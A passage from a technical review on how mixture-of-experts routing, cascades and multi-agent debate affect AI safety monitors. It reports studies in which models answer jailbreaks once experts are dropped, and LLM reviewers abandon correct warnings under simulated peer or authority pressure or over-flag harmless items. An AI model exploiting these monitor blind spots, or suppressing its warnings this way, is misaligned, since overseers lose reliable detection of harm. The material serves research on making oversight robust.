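The largest gain on a single benchmark from the moderate increase was 3.17 percentage points. The random control makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of the router would have helped, so the models probably contained useful experts that the router was underusing. The effect is small, though, and for Qwen3-VL the increase recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost by moving from text to images. Xu and colleagues acknowledge they have not strictly proved that the change in routing causes the errors.

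The remedy also depends on knowing what kind of expertise a question needs. Xu and colleagues identified the relevant experts from only 20 examples, but when they used simple arithmetic problems to find experts for geometry problems, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy fell by a percentage point. A developer would have no examples of a harm that nobody has anticipated.

### Training for bad routing

In *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, Teng, Li and Wen (2026) try to make bad routing less harmful rather than prevent it. They argue that spreading inputs evenly across experts does not make every expert competent. During training, they divide the model's prediction errors among the experts that ran, according to each expert's weight and the size of its output. Experts with larger running totals of error then count for more in the training objective. The router and the way the model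 runs stay the same.

In a model with 10.3 billion parameters, the method raised average performance on seven benchmarks from 66.3% to 67.7%. Balancing with a bias averaged 64.3%, even though Teng and colleagues tuned that method separately with a larger batch.

In a smaller model with 746 million parameters, Teng and colleagues replaced the experts the router had selected for each token with experts from the middle of its ranking. They measured the average loss, which is the mean of −ln of the probability the model gave to each correct next token.

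| Training | Normal routing | Forced bad routing | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.187 | 7.249 | 4.062 |
| Distributionally robust | 3.182 | 7.071 | 3.889 |

With standard training, bad routing made the correct token about 58 times less likely on average (e^4.062). The new method reduced the factor to 49, which leaves most of the damage in place. The choice of experts therefore strongly affects the model's predictions, though this test is harsher than an ordinary routing mistake, which might replace one expert out of six.

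It is also unclear whether the method helps the experts that run least. Teng and colleagues divide each expert's total error by the number of all tokens in the batch, not by the number that expert processed. Ignoring differences in weight and output size, an expert that runs on 1% of tokens with a loss of 6 gets a value of 0.06, while one that runs on 20% of tokens with a loss of 3 gets 0.6. The method therefore prioritizes the busier expert, although its error per token is smaller. Moderately used experts improved most in the results. Teng and colleagues have not yet tested the method on rare subjects or on heavily unbalanced training data.

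### Router confidence as a warning sign

A router might be less confident when it cannot choose well. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took 16 passages of ordinary web text and either shuffled the tokens or reversed their order. They measured the router's confidence by converting its scores to probabilities, taking the highest probability for each token, and averaging over the passage. Confidence was lower on the altered passages than on the originals.

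The proposed explanation is that training aligns the router with the patterns in ordinary text. Unfamiliar text produces values of h that match those patterns less well, so the scores are closer together. With four experts, for instance, the highest probability might fall from 0.40 towards 0.25, the value when all four probabilities are equal.

Collecting this signal would take little extra computation, because the router already calculates its scores. A system could use it to decide when to run more experts or send the request to a separate monitor. But scrambled text is much stranger than most dangerous requests. An instruction to delete a company's backups can be short, grammatical and similar to thousands of harmless instructions, while a safe request, such as one containing a poem in an obscure dialect, may look far more unusual.

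Wang and colleagues found that some later layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, used almost the same experts to read a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The choices of experts diverged only once the model began writing its answer. Checking only the prompt could therefore miss differences that appear later.

Investigating requests with low router confidence would also produce many false alarms. Suppose ten of 100,000 requests are dangerous, and a system investigates the 1,000 with the lowest confidence. Even if those 1,000 included half of the dangerous requests, 995 of the investigations would be false alarms. Researchers would have to compare harmful and harmless requests written in equally ordinary language to learn whether the real share is anywhere near half, and until they do, low router confidence is at best a sign of unfamiliar text.

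### Sending each request to one model

A request-level router runs only one of several complete models. Unlike an expert inside a layer, a skipped model could have produced its own verdict. An operator who logs the request can run the skipped model later to get that verdict, though perhaps too late to prevent harm.

Take the earlier panel in which each of seven monitors specialises in a different type of threat, detecting 90% of its own type and flagging everything else 2% of the time. If the router recognises the type of threat with probability r, and otherwise picks one of the wrong monitors, the chance of detection is

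0.9r + 0.02(1 − r)

| How the system chooses | Detection | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random monitor (r = 1/7) | 14.6% | 2% |
| Good router (r = 0.8) | 72.4% | 2% |
| Perfect router (r = 1) | 90.0% | 2% |
| All seven monitors, any-flag rule | 91.1% | 13.2% |

For most purposes, a perfect router would be better than running all seven monitors, because it would detect almost as much with far fewer false alarms and a seventh of the computation. But a router has to recognise a threat well enough to send it to the monitor that can detect it. Routers are often small models, and the router may be the component least likely to detect a subtle threat.

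Training a router on average quality and cost makes this worse. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a router that sends every dangerous request to the wrong model loses at most 0.01 percentage points of average accuracy. Almost any saving on the other 9,999 requests would outweigh that loss. A developer can avoid the problem by evaluating the router separately on dangerous requests, or by bypassing it for certain actions. For example, a system could run all seven monitors before an agent deletes data, whatever the router predicts.

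### Cascades that stop at a confident answer

A cascade tries models in turn until an answer seems good enough. This saves money on easy cases, but a model can be confident because it failed to detect the difficulty. If the cheap monitor gives a harmful record a score of 0.02, the cascade accepts the record as safe and never runs the monitor that would have scored it 0.95.

A cascade that can stop on "safe" therefore misses every harmful record that its first model confidently clears. Suppose ten of 100,000 records are harmful. A small monitor passes 10% of the harmless records and 30% of the harmful ones to a large monitor, and clears the rest. The large monitor detects 90% of the harmful records it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

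| | Large monitor reads everything | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Records read by the large monitor | 100,000 | about 10,000 |
| Harmful records caught, out of 10 | 9 | 2.7 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 100 |
| Total errors | about 1,001 | about 107 |

The cascade makes a ninth as many total errors as the large monitor at a tenth of the cost, but it misses 73% of the harmful records. A developer who compared only accuracy and cost would choose the cascade.

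Changing the stopping rule can recover much of the loss. Suppose the small monitor passes on every record it scores as even slightly suspicious, which includes 95% of harmful records and 20% of harmless ones. The cascade then catches 8.6 of the ten, and the large monitor still reads only a fifth of the records. But if the small monitor doesn't flag some kind of harm as even slightly suspicious, no threshold will help, short of passing on everything.

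A cascade could instead stop early on an alarm but never on a "safe" verdict. Every record that raises no alarm then goes through all the monitors, and the result is the same as under the any-flag rule. Most records are harmless, so this gives up nearly all the savings from stopping early.

Random checks of cleared records are slow to reveal a cascade's blind spot. In the original example, the small monitor clears seven harmful records in every 100,000. If the large monitor rereads a random 1% of the cleared records, it will find a harmful one about once in every 1.6 million records. Planting known harmful records reveals the blind spot much sooner. With 100 planted records, a developer would expect the small monitor to clear about 70, but the test covers only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant.

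## Whether a single expert can carry a safety warning

Like a cascade that never runs the right monitor, a mixture-of-experts model may skip the experts it needs. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, argue that the safety of such a model depends on the router activating the few experts that handle harmful requests. For a router to silence a warning in this way, three things must be true:

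1. One or a few experts do some of the work of recognising or refusing harmful requests.
2. The router sometimes leaves those experts out when the model needs them.
3. The rest of the model does not make up for the loss. This includes the other layers, any shared experts, and attention, which passes information between tokens.

No expert outputs a verdict, so researchers test these premises by counting how often the whole model refuses harmful requests. Refusal is an imperfect stand-in for a warning. A model may detect harm and still comply, or refuse a safe request because it contains an alarming word.

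### What experts specialise in

In the simplest account, each expert covers one subject, such as medicine or law. If so, one expert might cover fraud or weapons, and a developer could look for it.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested this against the rival account that each expert handles many unrelated features. A feature is a narrow pattern in the text, such as a topic or a grammatical construction. To find features, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a token's list of numbers, h, as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would select it. They then grouped descriptions of the features by meaning into about 50 clusters.

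An expert with a single subject would have all 20 features in one cluster. Features picked at random would occupy 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) = 16.6 clusters on average. The actual average was 11.3 in one layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in one layer of OLMoE, a small open model. Experts therefore cover many subjects, though their features are more alike than chance would make them. (The random figure assumes clusters of equal size. Unequal clusters would lower it, so the experts may be closer to random than they look.)

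Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why a single expert handles unrelated features. Such features rarely occur together, so one expert can process them without confusing them, and balancing the load over small batches spreads text on one subject across many experts. If they are right, an expert that helps to recognise fraud might also process chess notation, so a log showing that it ran would be weak evidence of fraud.

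Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, describe a "standing committee" of experts that the router favours whatever the subject. They ran exam questions from nine subject areas through three models. In the layers they highlight, two to five experts received 30% to 70.5% of the routing weight. The router consistently sent common words such as "the" and "what" to the same committee members, but sent technical terms to many other experts depending on context. Knowledge about a rare harm would therefore probably be held by experts outside the committee, and the router selects those experts less consistently.

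Wang, Xu and colleagues suppressed the committee of experts in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. In the three layers they highlight, the share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%. They did not systematically compare this with suppressing other experts that were used as heavily, so the damage may come from losing any heavily used experts. They also usually measured routing at the last token of each question, and that token may look much the same in every subject.

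Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that the committee appears partly because the test questions share syntax. In their own account of specialisation, the router multiplies h by a fixed matrix, so tokens with similar values of h must get similar scores. Specialisation therefore comes from how the model represents text, which researchers do not understand well either.

Researchers took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition mathematics problems and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they listed the experts that did 80% of the processing. The lists overlapped by about 60% when two models had solved the same problem, which was no more than when one model had solved two different problems. The way a solution was written evidently affected the choice of experts about as much as the problem it solved. If that is also true of dangerous requests, two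 wordings of the same request could reach different experts.

These accounts are partly compatible, and all but the first make a dedicated danger expert unlikely. Refusal could still depend heavily on a few experts that also do other work.

### Experts that matter for refusal

Sun and colleagues found that general questions activated a broad range of experts, while safety-related ones activated a narrow subset. That alone is weak evidence that the model depends on this subset for safety, because a router can use an expert often without the model depending on it, as the apparent image specialists in Kimi-VL showed. Further training the experts most active on safety-related questions also brought no clear advantage, and sometimes improved safety less than training experts in the middle of the ranking.

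MESA spreads safety behavior across more experts by training moderately used ones and adjusting the router to select them. It raised DeepSeek-V2-Lite's safety score on one set of jailbreaks from 43.4% to 90.9% and its school mathematics score from 56% to 66%. Ordinary safety training of the whole model reached 77.7% on the same jailbreaks but cut the mathematics score to 16%. MESA's gains in Qwen3 came with a drop of about 4.5 points on a hard science exam.

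*SAFEx* comes closest to describing a warning expert, since it identifies a group of experts that specialises in detecting harmful content.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, use the term "safety-critical expert" for something quite different. They start with pairs of prompts that make the same harmful request. The model refuses the plain version and answers the disguised one. For each expert they calculate

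difference = share of disguised prompts that activate it − share of plain prompts that activate it

An expert that runs on 45% of the disguised prompts and 30% of the plain ones scores 0.15. The method selects the experts with the largest differences, about 10% to 15% of each layer. These experts are more active when refusal fails, so their activity is closer to the opposite of a warning.

Training then alternates between two steps. In the first, Liang and colleagues freeze the router and train only the selected experts to refuse the disguised prompts. In the second, they freeze the experts and train the router to treat disguised prompts more like plain ones. After training on three kinds of disguise, OLMoE gave harmless answers at least 98% of the time, up from between 10% and 47%, depending on the disguise. Qwen3's rate rose from less than 10% to 100%. Qwen3 also refused 24% of safe requests,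 up from 5%, though training all its parameters raised that figure to between 50% and 97%.

To check that they had trained the right experts, Liang and colleagues replaced those experts in the trained OLMoE with their original versions. The share of harmless answers fell from 100% to 31%, but only to 92% when they restored the same number of randomly chosen experts. Putting only the trained experts into the original model raised the share from 10% to 74%.

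Most of the repair is clearly in the selected experts, but this shows where training put the new refusals, not necessarily where the original ones came from. The repair also involved more than a hundred of OLMoE's 1,024 experts. When Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3 on only one kind of disguise, it gave harmless answers to all requests in that disguise, but to only 0% and 6% of requests in the other two. If the selected experts had held a general ability to recognise harm, training them should have helped more widely.

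Some harms may not depend on a small group of experts. Lee and Choi (2026), in *Routing Sensitivity Without Controllability*, found that inserting a word such as "female" into a sentence shifts the routing across dozens of experts. In OLMoE, they lowered the router's scores for the experts that reacted most to such words. This reduced the model's preference for stereotyped sentences by 4.4 percentage points, but random changes to the scores reduced it by 5.3 points. The preference also moved in one other model, DeepSeekMoE, but neither model produced measurably less biased text.

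Marbut and Wheeler (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, conclude that refusal has no single mechanism and is spread unevenly across a model. So there is good evidence that some experts matter much more to refusal than others, but little evidence that any single expert acts as an alarm.

### When experts are left out

If leaving experts out weakens refusal, changing only a model's routing should change its behavior. Liang and colleagues tested this on a version of OLMoE that had undergone ordinary safety training of all its parameters. It gave harmless answers to at least 99% of disguised requests. When they forced it to process the prompts with the experts that the original model's router had chosen, the figure fell to between 54% and 61%. Much of the training's effect therefore came from sending prompts to different experts. A model can contain experts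 that would lead it to refuse and still comply if its router chooses others.

The same test reduced harmless answers by only four to six points in the model trained with the paper's own method. However, that method had changed the routing much less, so restoring the original routing disturbed the model less. Forcing a model to use unfamiliar combinations of experts can also harm it in ways unrelated to safety.

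Some operators run fewer experts per token to make a model faster. In *SafeStart*, Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects refusal. They gave models 472 harmful requests, each with an instruction not to refuse, and ran only about two thirds to three quarters of the experts the router would normally select. A separate model judged whether each answer was harmful. "Rescaled" in the table means the weights of the selected experts always add up to a fixed total.

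| Model | Shared experts | Weights | Harmful answers, all selected experts | Harmful answers, fewer experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | yes | not rescaled | 46.6% | 65.0% |
| OLMoE | no | not rescaled | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | yes | not rescaled | 43.6% | 50.2% |
| Ling-lite | yes | rescaled | 41.7% | 42.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | no | rescaled | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3 | no | rescaled | 10.0% | 5.8% |
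| Moonlight | yes | rescaled | 86.9% | 81.6% |

Repeating the test on an unchanged model changed the result by up to 2.75 points. The first three models gave significantly more harmful answers, although their accuracy on a general-knowledge exam fell by less than two points. Qwen3 and Moonlight became safer. When people labelled the answers and counted only clearly harmful ones, the increase was 13.6 points for Qwen1.5-MoE and 2.5 points for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The DeepSeek-V2-Lite increase is small enough to be chance.

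Based on the column on weights, removing the experts may have affected refusals by reducing the routed experts' total weight, rather than because the missing experts were responsible for refusals. Suppose four selected experts have weights of 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and the model does not rescale them. Removing the last expert cuts the total from 0.50 to 0.45, so the routed experts have a tenth less weight in the layer's output, even if the missing one had nothing useful to add.

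Potraghloo and colleagues tested the effect of removing experts separately from the effect of reducing their weights. Reducing the weights while keeping every expert increased harmful answers in all three affected models. Removing experts while restoring the total weight increased harmful answers only in Qwen1.5-MoE, so the loss of particular experts mattered by itself only in that model.

Even in that model, the operator removed experts that the router had selected. The result shows that a change in routing can remove a refusal, but not how often a normally working router skips an expert that would have led to one. A direct test would take harmful requests that a model answers, force it to run some of the skipped experts, and compare the number of new refusals with the number after adding random experts. The experiment on mathematics problems in images used a similar design, but nobody has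 yet done this for refusals.

### Whether the rest of the model compensates

Qwen1.5-MoE had the largest increase in harmful answers, even though it has a shared expert as wide as four of its routed experts. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has two shared experts, was also affected. Shared experts evidently do not guarantee that a model will keep refusing harmful requests.

Shared experts can be trained to contribute more to safety. Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, looked for safety neurons, the units inside experts that matter most for refusing harmful requests. In four models, these neurons were 63% to 89% as dense in shared experts as in routed experts. They then trained small additions to the shared experts, at most 0.25% of each model's parameters, to prefer safe answers. This reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 60%, while the average score on five capability benchmarks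 fell by at most 1.4%. The improvement does not depend on which experts the router chooses.

Later processing does not reliably repair an early loss. Potraghloo and colleagues ran fewer experts only while the model read the prompt and produced its first token, then restored the others. This caused 91% of the increase in harmful answers for Qwen1.5-MoE and 62% for OLMoE. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so an answer that starts by complying tends to continue that way. Of the 101 answers that became harmful in Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 differed from the original answer at the first token.

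The remedy, SafeStart, therefore runs all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens, and fewer afterwards. In the three affected models, it reduced the change in harmful answers to between −0.6 and +1.3 points and kept at least 85% of the speed gain at moderate loads. On 889 new requests, harmful answers rose by 0.6 to 2.6 points with SafeStart, compared with 5.8 to 21.4 without it. The protection is weaker when the choice between complying and refusing comes later in a model's answer.

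Potraghloo and colleagues also found that running fewer experts shifted h at the end of the prompt along the direction that normally separates harmless requests from harmful ones, making a harmful request look more harmless. Undoing this shift removed 97% of the increase that arose at the first token in Qwen1.5-MoE and 71% in OLMoE. Shifts in random directions had no such effect.

This suggests that refusal works roughly like a total to which many components contribute. Suppose a model refuses when the total exceeds 1. A plain harmful request might bring it to 1.5, and losing 0.2 from missing experts would change nothing. Adding an instruction not to refuse might lower the total to 1.1, and the same loss would then bring it to 0.9, so the model would comply. This would explain why running Qwen1.5-MoE with fewer experts did not increase its harmful answers to plain requests. These experiments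 did not alter attention, so how much it contributes to the total is still unknown.

### Removing experts permanently

Pruning deletes experts to make a model smaller, and merging combines several experts into one. Unlike running fewer experts per token, both remove the original experts from the model, so the router can no longer select them. *Beyond Retraining-Free MoE Compression* (2026) points out that adjusting the router afterwards generally cannot recover a deleted expert's contribution unless a remaining expert already does something similar.

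After experts are merged, the router can no longer choose one of them without the others, a drawback merging shares with averaging. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, found that pruning works better than merging for generating text. *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression* reports that merging also caused the least stable changes in fairness and safety in two models. Its results depended heavily on how much safety-related data the researchers used. Some heavily pruned models looked steadier on fairness benchmarks even though their text differed more from the original model's.

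*It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (2026) is more reassuring: scores for safety, bias and ethics stayed broadly stable after pruning. However, the tests behind those scores covered gender bias, truthfulness and moral reasoning, and did not measure whether a model refuses a harmful request. The paper also notes that most earlier pruning work included no tests of this kind.

Removing experts from a model can do damage that some tests miss. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b, choosing those used most on a single paragraph of text. The model's prediction error rose by less than 10% on prompts but substantially on text that included answers. A test on prompts alone would have suggested that the other 20 experts were dispensable.

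### How far the committee comparison goes

A system can lose an expert's contribution, like that of an outvoted committee member, without any visible drop in average performance. A developer who checked only exam scores would have approved the faster Qwen1.5-MoE.

Even when an expert runs, it contributes only numbers, and their effect depends on the other experts, the later layers and the request. An ensemble's effective number of members and the correlation between their errors therefore have no direct equivalent in a mixture-of-experts model.

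Running more experts does not always make a model safer, unlike adding monitors under the any-flag rule, which catches more harm with each one. Qwen3 and Moonlight both gave fewer harmful answers with fewer experts. The experts that Liang and colleagues had to retrain also ran more often when the model complied. Restoring all the usual experts only returns a model to its normal behaviour, which in Qwen1.5-MoE meant answering nearly half of the harmful requests that came with an instruction not to refuse.

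A developer who wants to preserve a lone objection therefore needs a complete monitor that reports its own result. If that monitor is itself a mixture-of-experts model, the developer should retest it on known harmful records whenever the number of experts it runs changes.

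## Discussion before the vote

Even a complete monitor may not report what it first concluded if it reads the other monitors' verdicts before it votes. Many panels of language models work this way. In a typical multi-agent debate, each member answers alone, reads the others' answers and then answers again, often for several rounds. An aggregation rule combines only the final answers. Of the debate systems in the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), 46.4% use a majority vote, 13.4% have a judge evaluate the arguments, and 5.2% use weighted votes.

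Suppose the monitor that gave 0.95 reads six reports of 0.02 and lowers its own score to 0.02. The maximum of the seven scores is then 0.02, so even the any-flag rule raises no alarm.

### Withholding and internalising

A member withholds an objection when it states the majority's answer but still holds a different one. It internalises the majority's answer when it comes to hold the answer it stated. A developer might still recover a withheld objection by querying the member privately, but not after the member has internalised the majority's answer.

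Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, built a mathematical model of both behaviours. Each member has a private answer and makes a public statement, either of which can be right or wrong, and the others see only the statement. In every round, a member compares its private answer with the majority of the statements it can see:

1. If the two agree, it states its private answer.
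2. If they differ, it withholds with probability c. Having withheld, it internalises the majority's answer with probability a.
3. A member that states its own answer may then reconsider. The probability is ρ times the share of visible statements that disagree with it, and reconsidering leads to the right answer with probability r.

Now suppose that nearly every member is wrong, so a member that is right always faces a wrong majority. It withholds with probability c, and if it withholds, it loses the right answer with probability a. The expected loss from withholding is therefore ca.

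With probability 1 − c it speaks. Every statement it sees disagrees with it, so it switches to the wrong answer with probability ρ(1 − r). But its own statement also makes others reconsider. If each member sees q statements, this one makes up 1/q of what an observer sees, so each of about q observers reconsiders with probability ρ/q. Between them they gain ρr right answers on average. The net gain from speaking is

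γ = ρr − ρ(1 − r) = ρ(2r − 1)

The correct minority grows only if (1 − c)γ is larger than ca, which is the same as

c < c* = γ / (γ + a)

With ρ = 1 and r = 0.8, γ is 0.6. If a is 0.5, the critical rate c* is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. When members withhold 30% of the time, speaking gains 0.42 and withholding loses 0.15, so the minority grows. When they withhold 80% of the time, speaking gains 0.12 and withholding loses 0.40, so the minority dies out.

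If members never internalise, c* is 1, and a correct minority can grow unless members always withhold. If reconsidering is no better than a coin toss, γ is zero or negative, and the minority cannot grow even when everybody speaks. The second case is the worrying one for safety monitors, because six monitors that cannot recognise a harm may be no better at judging it after they read the seventh's warning.

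The formula applies to a large group choosing between two answers, where each member sees at least three others, so 0.55 is not a design limit for a panel of seven. Recovery is easier with more than two options, because wrong votes can be divided among several answers.

### Hidden clues and nine language models

Mansuri and colleagues tested the model on hidden-profile tasks, which the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985 to study human groups. In such a task, every member has some of the same information, which points to the wrong answer, and the group can find the right answer only if members share their private clues.

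Five copies of one language model formed a hiring panel that had to choose the candidate with more good findings. All five read a briefing that listed three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Each member also had private notes. An ordinary member's notes added one finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger, so that member saw the weaker candidate ahead 4–3. An informed member's notes added one for the weaker candidate and four for the stronger, which put the stronger candidate ahead 5–4. If five ordinary members combined the briefing with all their notes, and no two notes were the same, the stronger candidate would win 11–8.

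Between zero and three members were informed, which determined how many started with the right answer. In each of three rounds, a member publicly recommended a candidate and could reveal one private note. Mansuri and colleagues also queried the same model separately for an answer that nobody on the panel would see. In this experiment, "private belief" means only that answer, and they do not claim that it is what a model believes.

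A round counted as withholding when a member whose last private answer opposed the majority publicly gave the majority's answer. It also counted as internalising if the member's private answer in that round matched the public one. The counts therefore include honest changes of mind. In models that reason before answering, the visible evidence favoured the majority in most of the rounds counted as withholding, so many of these members had probably just followed that evidence.

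Instructions changed how often members withheld. Members withheld least when they were asked for honest answers and told that a lone correct dissent was worth more to the team than agreement. They withheld most when they were asked to defer to the emerging consensus unless they were certain it was wrong, and warned against contradicting the group. Across 45 combinations of model, instruction and reasoning setting, the further withholding rose above c*, the less discussion improved on the initial vote.

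Mansuri and colleagues tested whether withholding causes the loss by overriding the public statements of four models. When they made every member state the majority's answer, the gain from discussion nearly disappeared. When they instead published each member's private answer, the gain rose only for GPT-4o-mini, the one model whose public and private answers had differed.

Switching reasoning off, or to low in the one model that didn't allow it to be switched off, increased the gain from discussion in all six models compared. Withholding did not change consistently, but internalising fell or stayed the same, and members who reconsidered moved towards the right answer more often. Reasoning models withheld less than GPT-4o-mini and made better use of the evidence revealed in discussion, but they tended to reveal only notes that supported their own recommendation. GPT-4o-mini, although the weaker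 model, revealed more of the decisive notes and gained more from discussion.

The experiment does not show that monitors work better without reasoning. It measured what discussion added in a task that no participant could solve without trading clues, and a monitor working alone may well need to reason. The results do suggest that a stronger monitor is not automatically a better participant in a discussion.

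On two of three other benchmarks, the gain from discussion also fell as withholding rose above c*. On the third, which splits the documents needed for multi-step questions among the members, the relation was unclear. Reconsidering did more harm than good there, which put c* at zero, yet discussion still helped a little. The model also underestimated how often panels recovered from a wrong majority, because real recoveries happened when discussion revealed a hidden clue, which the model does not represent. The model is therefore better at ranking panels than at predicting how often each one will succeed.

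Members withheld least when a single private clue ruled out one of the options, and most when even the crucial clue was weak compared with the shared description. A monitor that can point to the command that deletes a backup is probably more likely to stick to its warning than one with a vague suspicion.

### A shared wrong message

The rise in severity scores in Hu and Qu's *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* showed that social pressure can also create a false warning. The six reviewers, open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, also labelled items from six safety datasets as safe or unsafe. Each reviewer judged an item alone, then again after reading a message in which six simulated peers all gave the wrong label. In a control condition, the peers abstained. The panel flagged an item when at least four reviewers labelled it unsafe.

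| | Average reviewer | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, judging alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| False alarms, peers abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| False alarms, peers say "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% |
| Misses, peers abstain | 8.2% | 6.3% |
| Misses, peers say "safe" | 22.1% | 7.7% |

Here the verdicts that disappeared were the "safe" ones. All six reviewers, for example, first rated a question about the best way to gut a fish as safe, then changed their verdict after the message. Verdicts were no more stable in clear cases, as reviewers reversed 85.7% of their "safe" verdicts on harmless items they had rated 0 out of 10 for severity, compared with 65.0% on harmless items they had rated higher.

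Majority voting worked as designed, and it made the shift worse. If six reviewers each independently flag 87.5% of harmless items, at least four of them will flag an item 97% of the time. Several reviewers were well above that average, which accounts for the remaining 3%. Before the message, majority voting had helped because the reviewers were wrong less often and on different items.

Misses barely changed because reviewers resisted pushes towards "safe". Reviewers who disagreed with an "unsafe" label switched to it 75% of the time, but those who disagreed with a "safe" label switched only 17% of the time. The pooled figure hides differences between datasets. Misses rose from 3.2% to 11.8% on everyday moral judgements and from 1.0% to 6.1% on toxic dialogue, while they fell on two other datasets.

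A claim of authority did more harm to correct warnings. When a supposed senior reviewer called harmful items safe, Qwen2.5-7B withdrew 99.4% of its correct warnings and Llama-3.1-8B withdrew 75.8%. Two other models withdrew about a third each, and the last two withdrew none. If these rates applied independently to items that all six models had flagged when reviewing alone, a four-vote threshold would still flag only about 56% of them. The any-flag rule would flag all of them, because two models never withdrew a correct warning.

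The peers' messages were text written in advance, so the experiment does not show what happens when real members discuss an item. Hu and Qu also ran small tests on newer proprietary models and found no steady improvement. GPT-4.1-mini changed 8% to 20% of its correct "safe" verdicts, depending on the dataset, while the later GPT-5.4-mini changed 12% to 58%.

### Correct minorities in medical panels

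Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, studied real exchanges between models in six systems where language models play medical specialists who discuss a case and agree on an answer. A separate model audited 14,400 cases for ten kinds of failure. One was the suppression of a correct minority, in which at least one member gave the right answer but the final summary or decision kept the majority's wrong one. In one radiology case, a minority noticed that the ventricles of the brain were enlarged, but the summary adopted the view of the two members who had called them normal.

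Suppression occurred in 5.1% of the cases audited for it. (One system simply counts votes and writes no summary, so the audit left it out.)

| Dataset | Material | Correct minority suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | text | 2.9% |
| PubMedQA | text | 4.0% |
| MedXpertQA | text | 6.8% |
| PathVQA | images | 6.4% |
| VQA-RAD | images | 7.4% |
| SLAKE | images | 3.2% |

These rates are shares of all audited cases, including those with no disagreement and those in which the minority was wrong. If a correct minority arose in 10% of cases, a rate of 5.1% would mean that the systems lost about half of the correct minorities. If one arose in 30% of cases, they lost about one in six. The published rates do not show how often a correct minority arose.

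Suppression varied more by language model than by dataset. On text questions, it affected 1.1% of cases with Gemini 3 Flash and 7.4% with Qwen-3.

Suppression also rose with the number of rounds, from about 4% of the summaries and decisions in the first round to between 17% and 19% in the second and third. Part of this increase is presumably because panels that agree at once have no reason to continue, which leaves more disputed cases in the later rounds. But the discussions would have helped dissenters little, since members repeated their initial views in 98% of cases instead of re-examining the evidence. Sometimes the final responder made the opposite error and gave a lone specialist too much weight.

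The auditing model somewhat over-reported suppression. Three medical professionals checked 20 instances it had flagged and 20 it had not. By majority vote, they confirmed 14 of the flagged instances and found no suppression in the unflagged ones. Correcting for the false positives would lower the overall rate to about 3.6%, but 20 unflagged instances are too few to rule out a fair number of missed cases.

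### Whether debate beats a plain vote

Discussion is worthwhile only if it creates more correct answers than it destroys. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debates among five copies of a small model with a majority vote on the copies' first answers. Across seven benchmarks, the vote averaged 76.9% with Qwen2.5-7B, and the best debate format averaged 73.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 72.4% and 69.9%. Both methods beat a single model.

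Most of the gap for Qwen comes from one arithmetic benchmark, on which the vote scored 99% and that debate format scored 76%. Without that benchmark, both average about 73% for Qwen, and the vote still leads by about two points for Llama. The results are therefore better evidence that debate added little to a vote than that it was generally harmful.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a theorem. Suppose a member has a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then receives five answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears. If the other members are equally good, an average of three answers will be right and two wrong. The member's expected weights become 6 and 4, so its expected accuracy is still 60%. Individual debates move towards or away from the truth, but the average does not change.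 Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

Debate can make a panel's vote less accurate even when it leaves the members' average accuracy unchanged. If five independent members are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. If debate brings them all to the same answer, the vote can no longer correct individual errors, and the majority is right only 60% of the time.

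The theorem assumes that members count answers without judging them, and most replies to it drop that assumption. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected accuracy rises if members attach confidence scores that tend to be higher when they are right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) proves a similar result for models trained so that their private criticism of the debate favours the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the theorem alongside a rival theory by Hu and colleagues (2025), a different team from Hu and Qu. In that theory, the panel does better in the next round if at least one response strongly fits the truth than if none does.

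These results are compatible. The dispute is about whether members can recognise a right answer when they read one, which in the critical-rate model means whether γ is positive. Someone must also have proposed a right answer. *When Debate Helps* (2026) found that debate gained more when the first answers contained more correct proposals for members to adopt.

The gains from discussion can be small even in systems designed to capture them. *HCP-MAD* (2026) reports 54.04% on a difficult science benchmark with a weighted vote after debate, and 52.53% with a simple vote among independent members. Those percentages match 107 and 104 correct answers out of 198, a difference of three questions.

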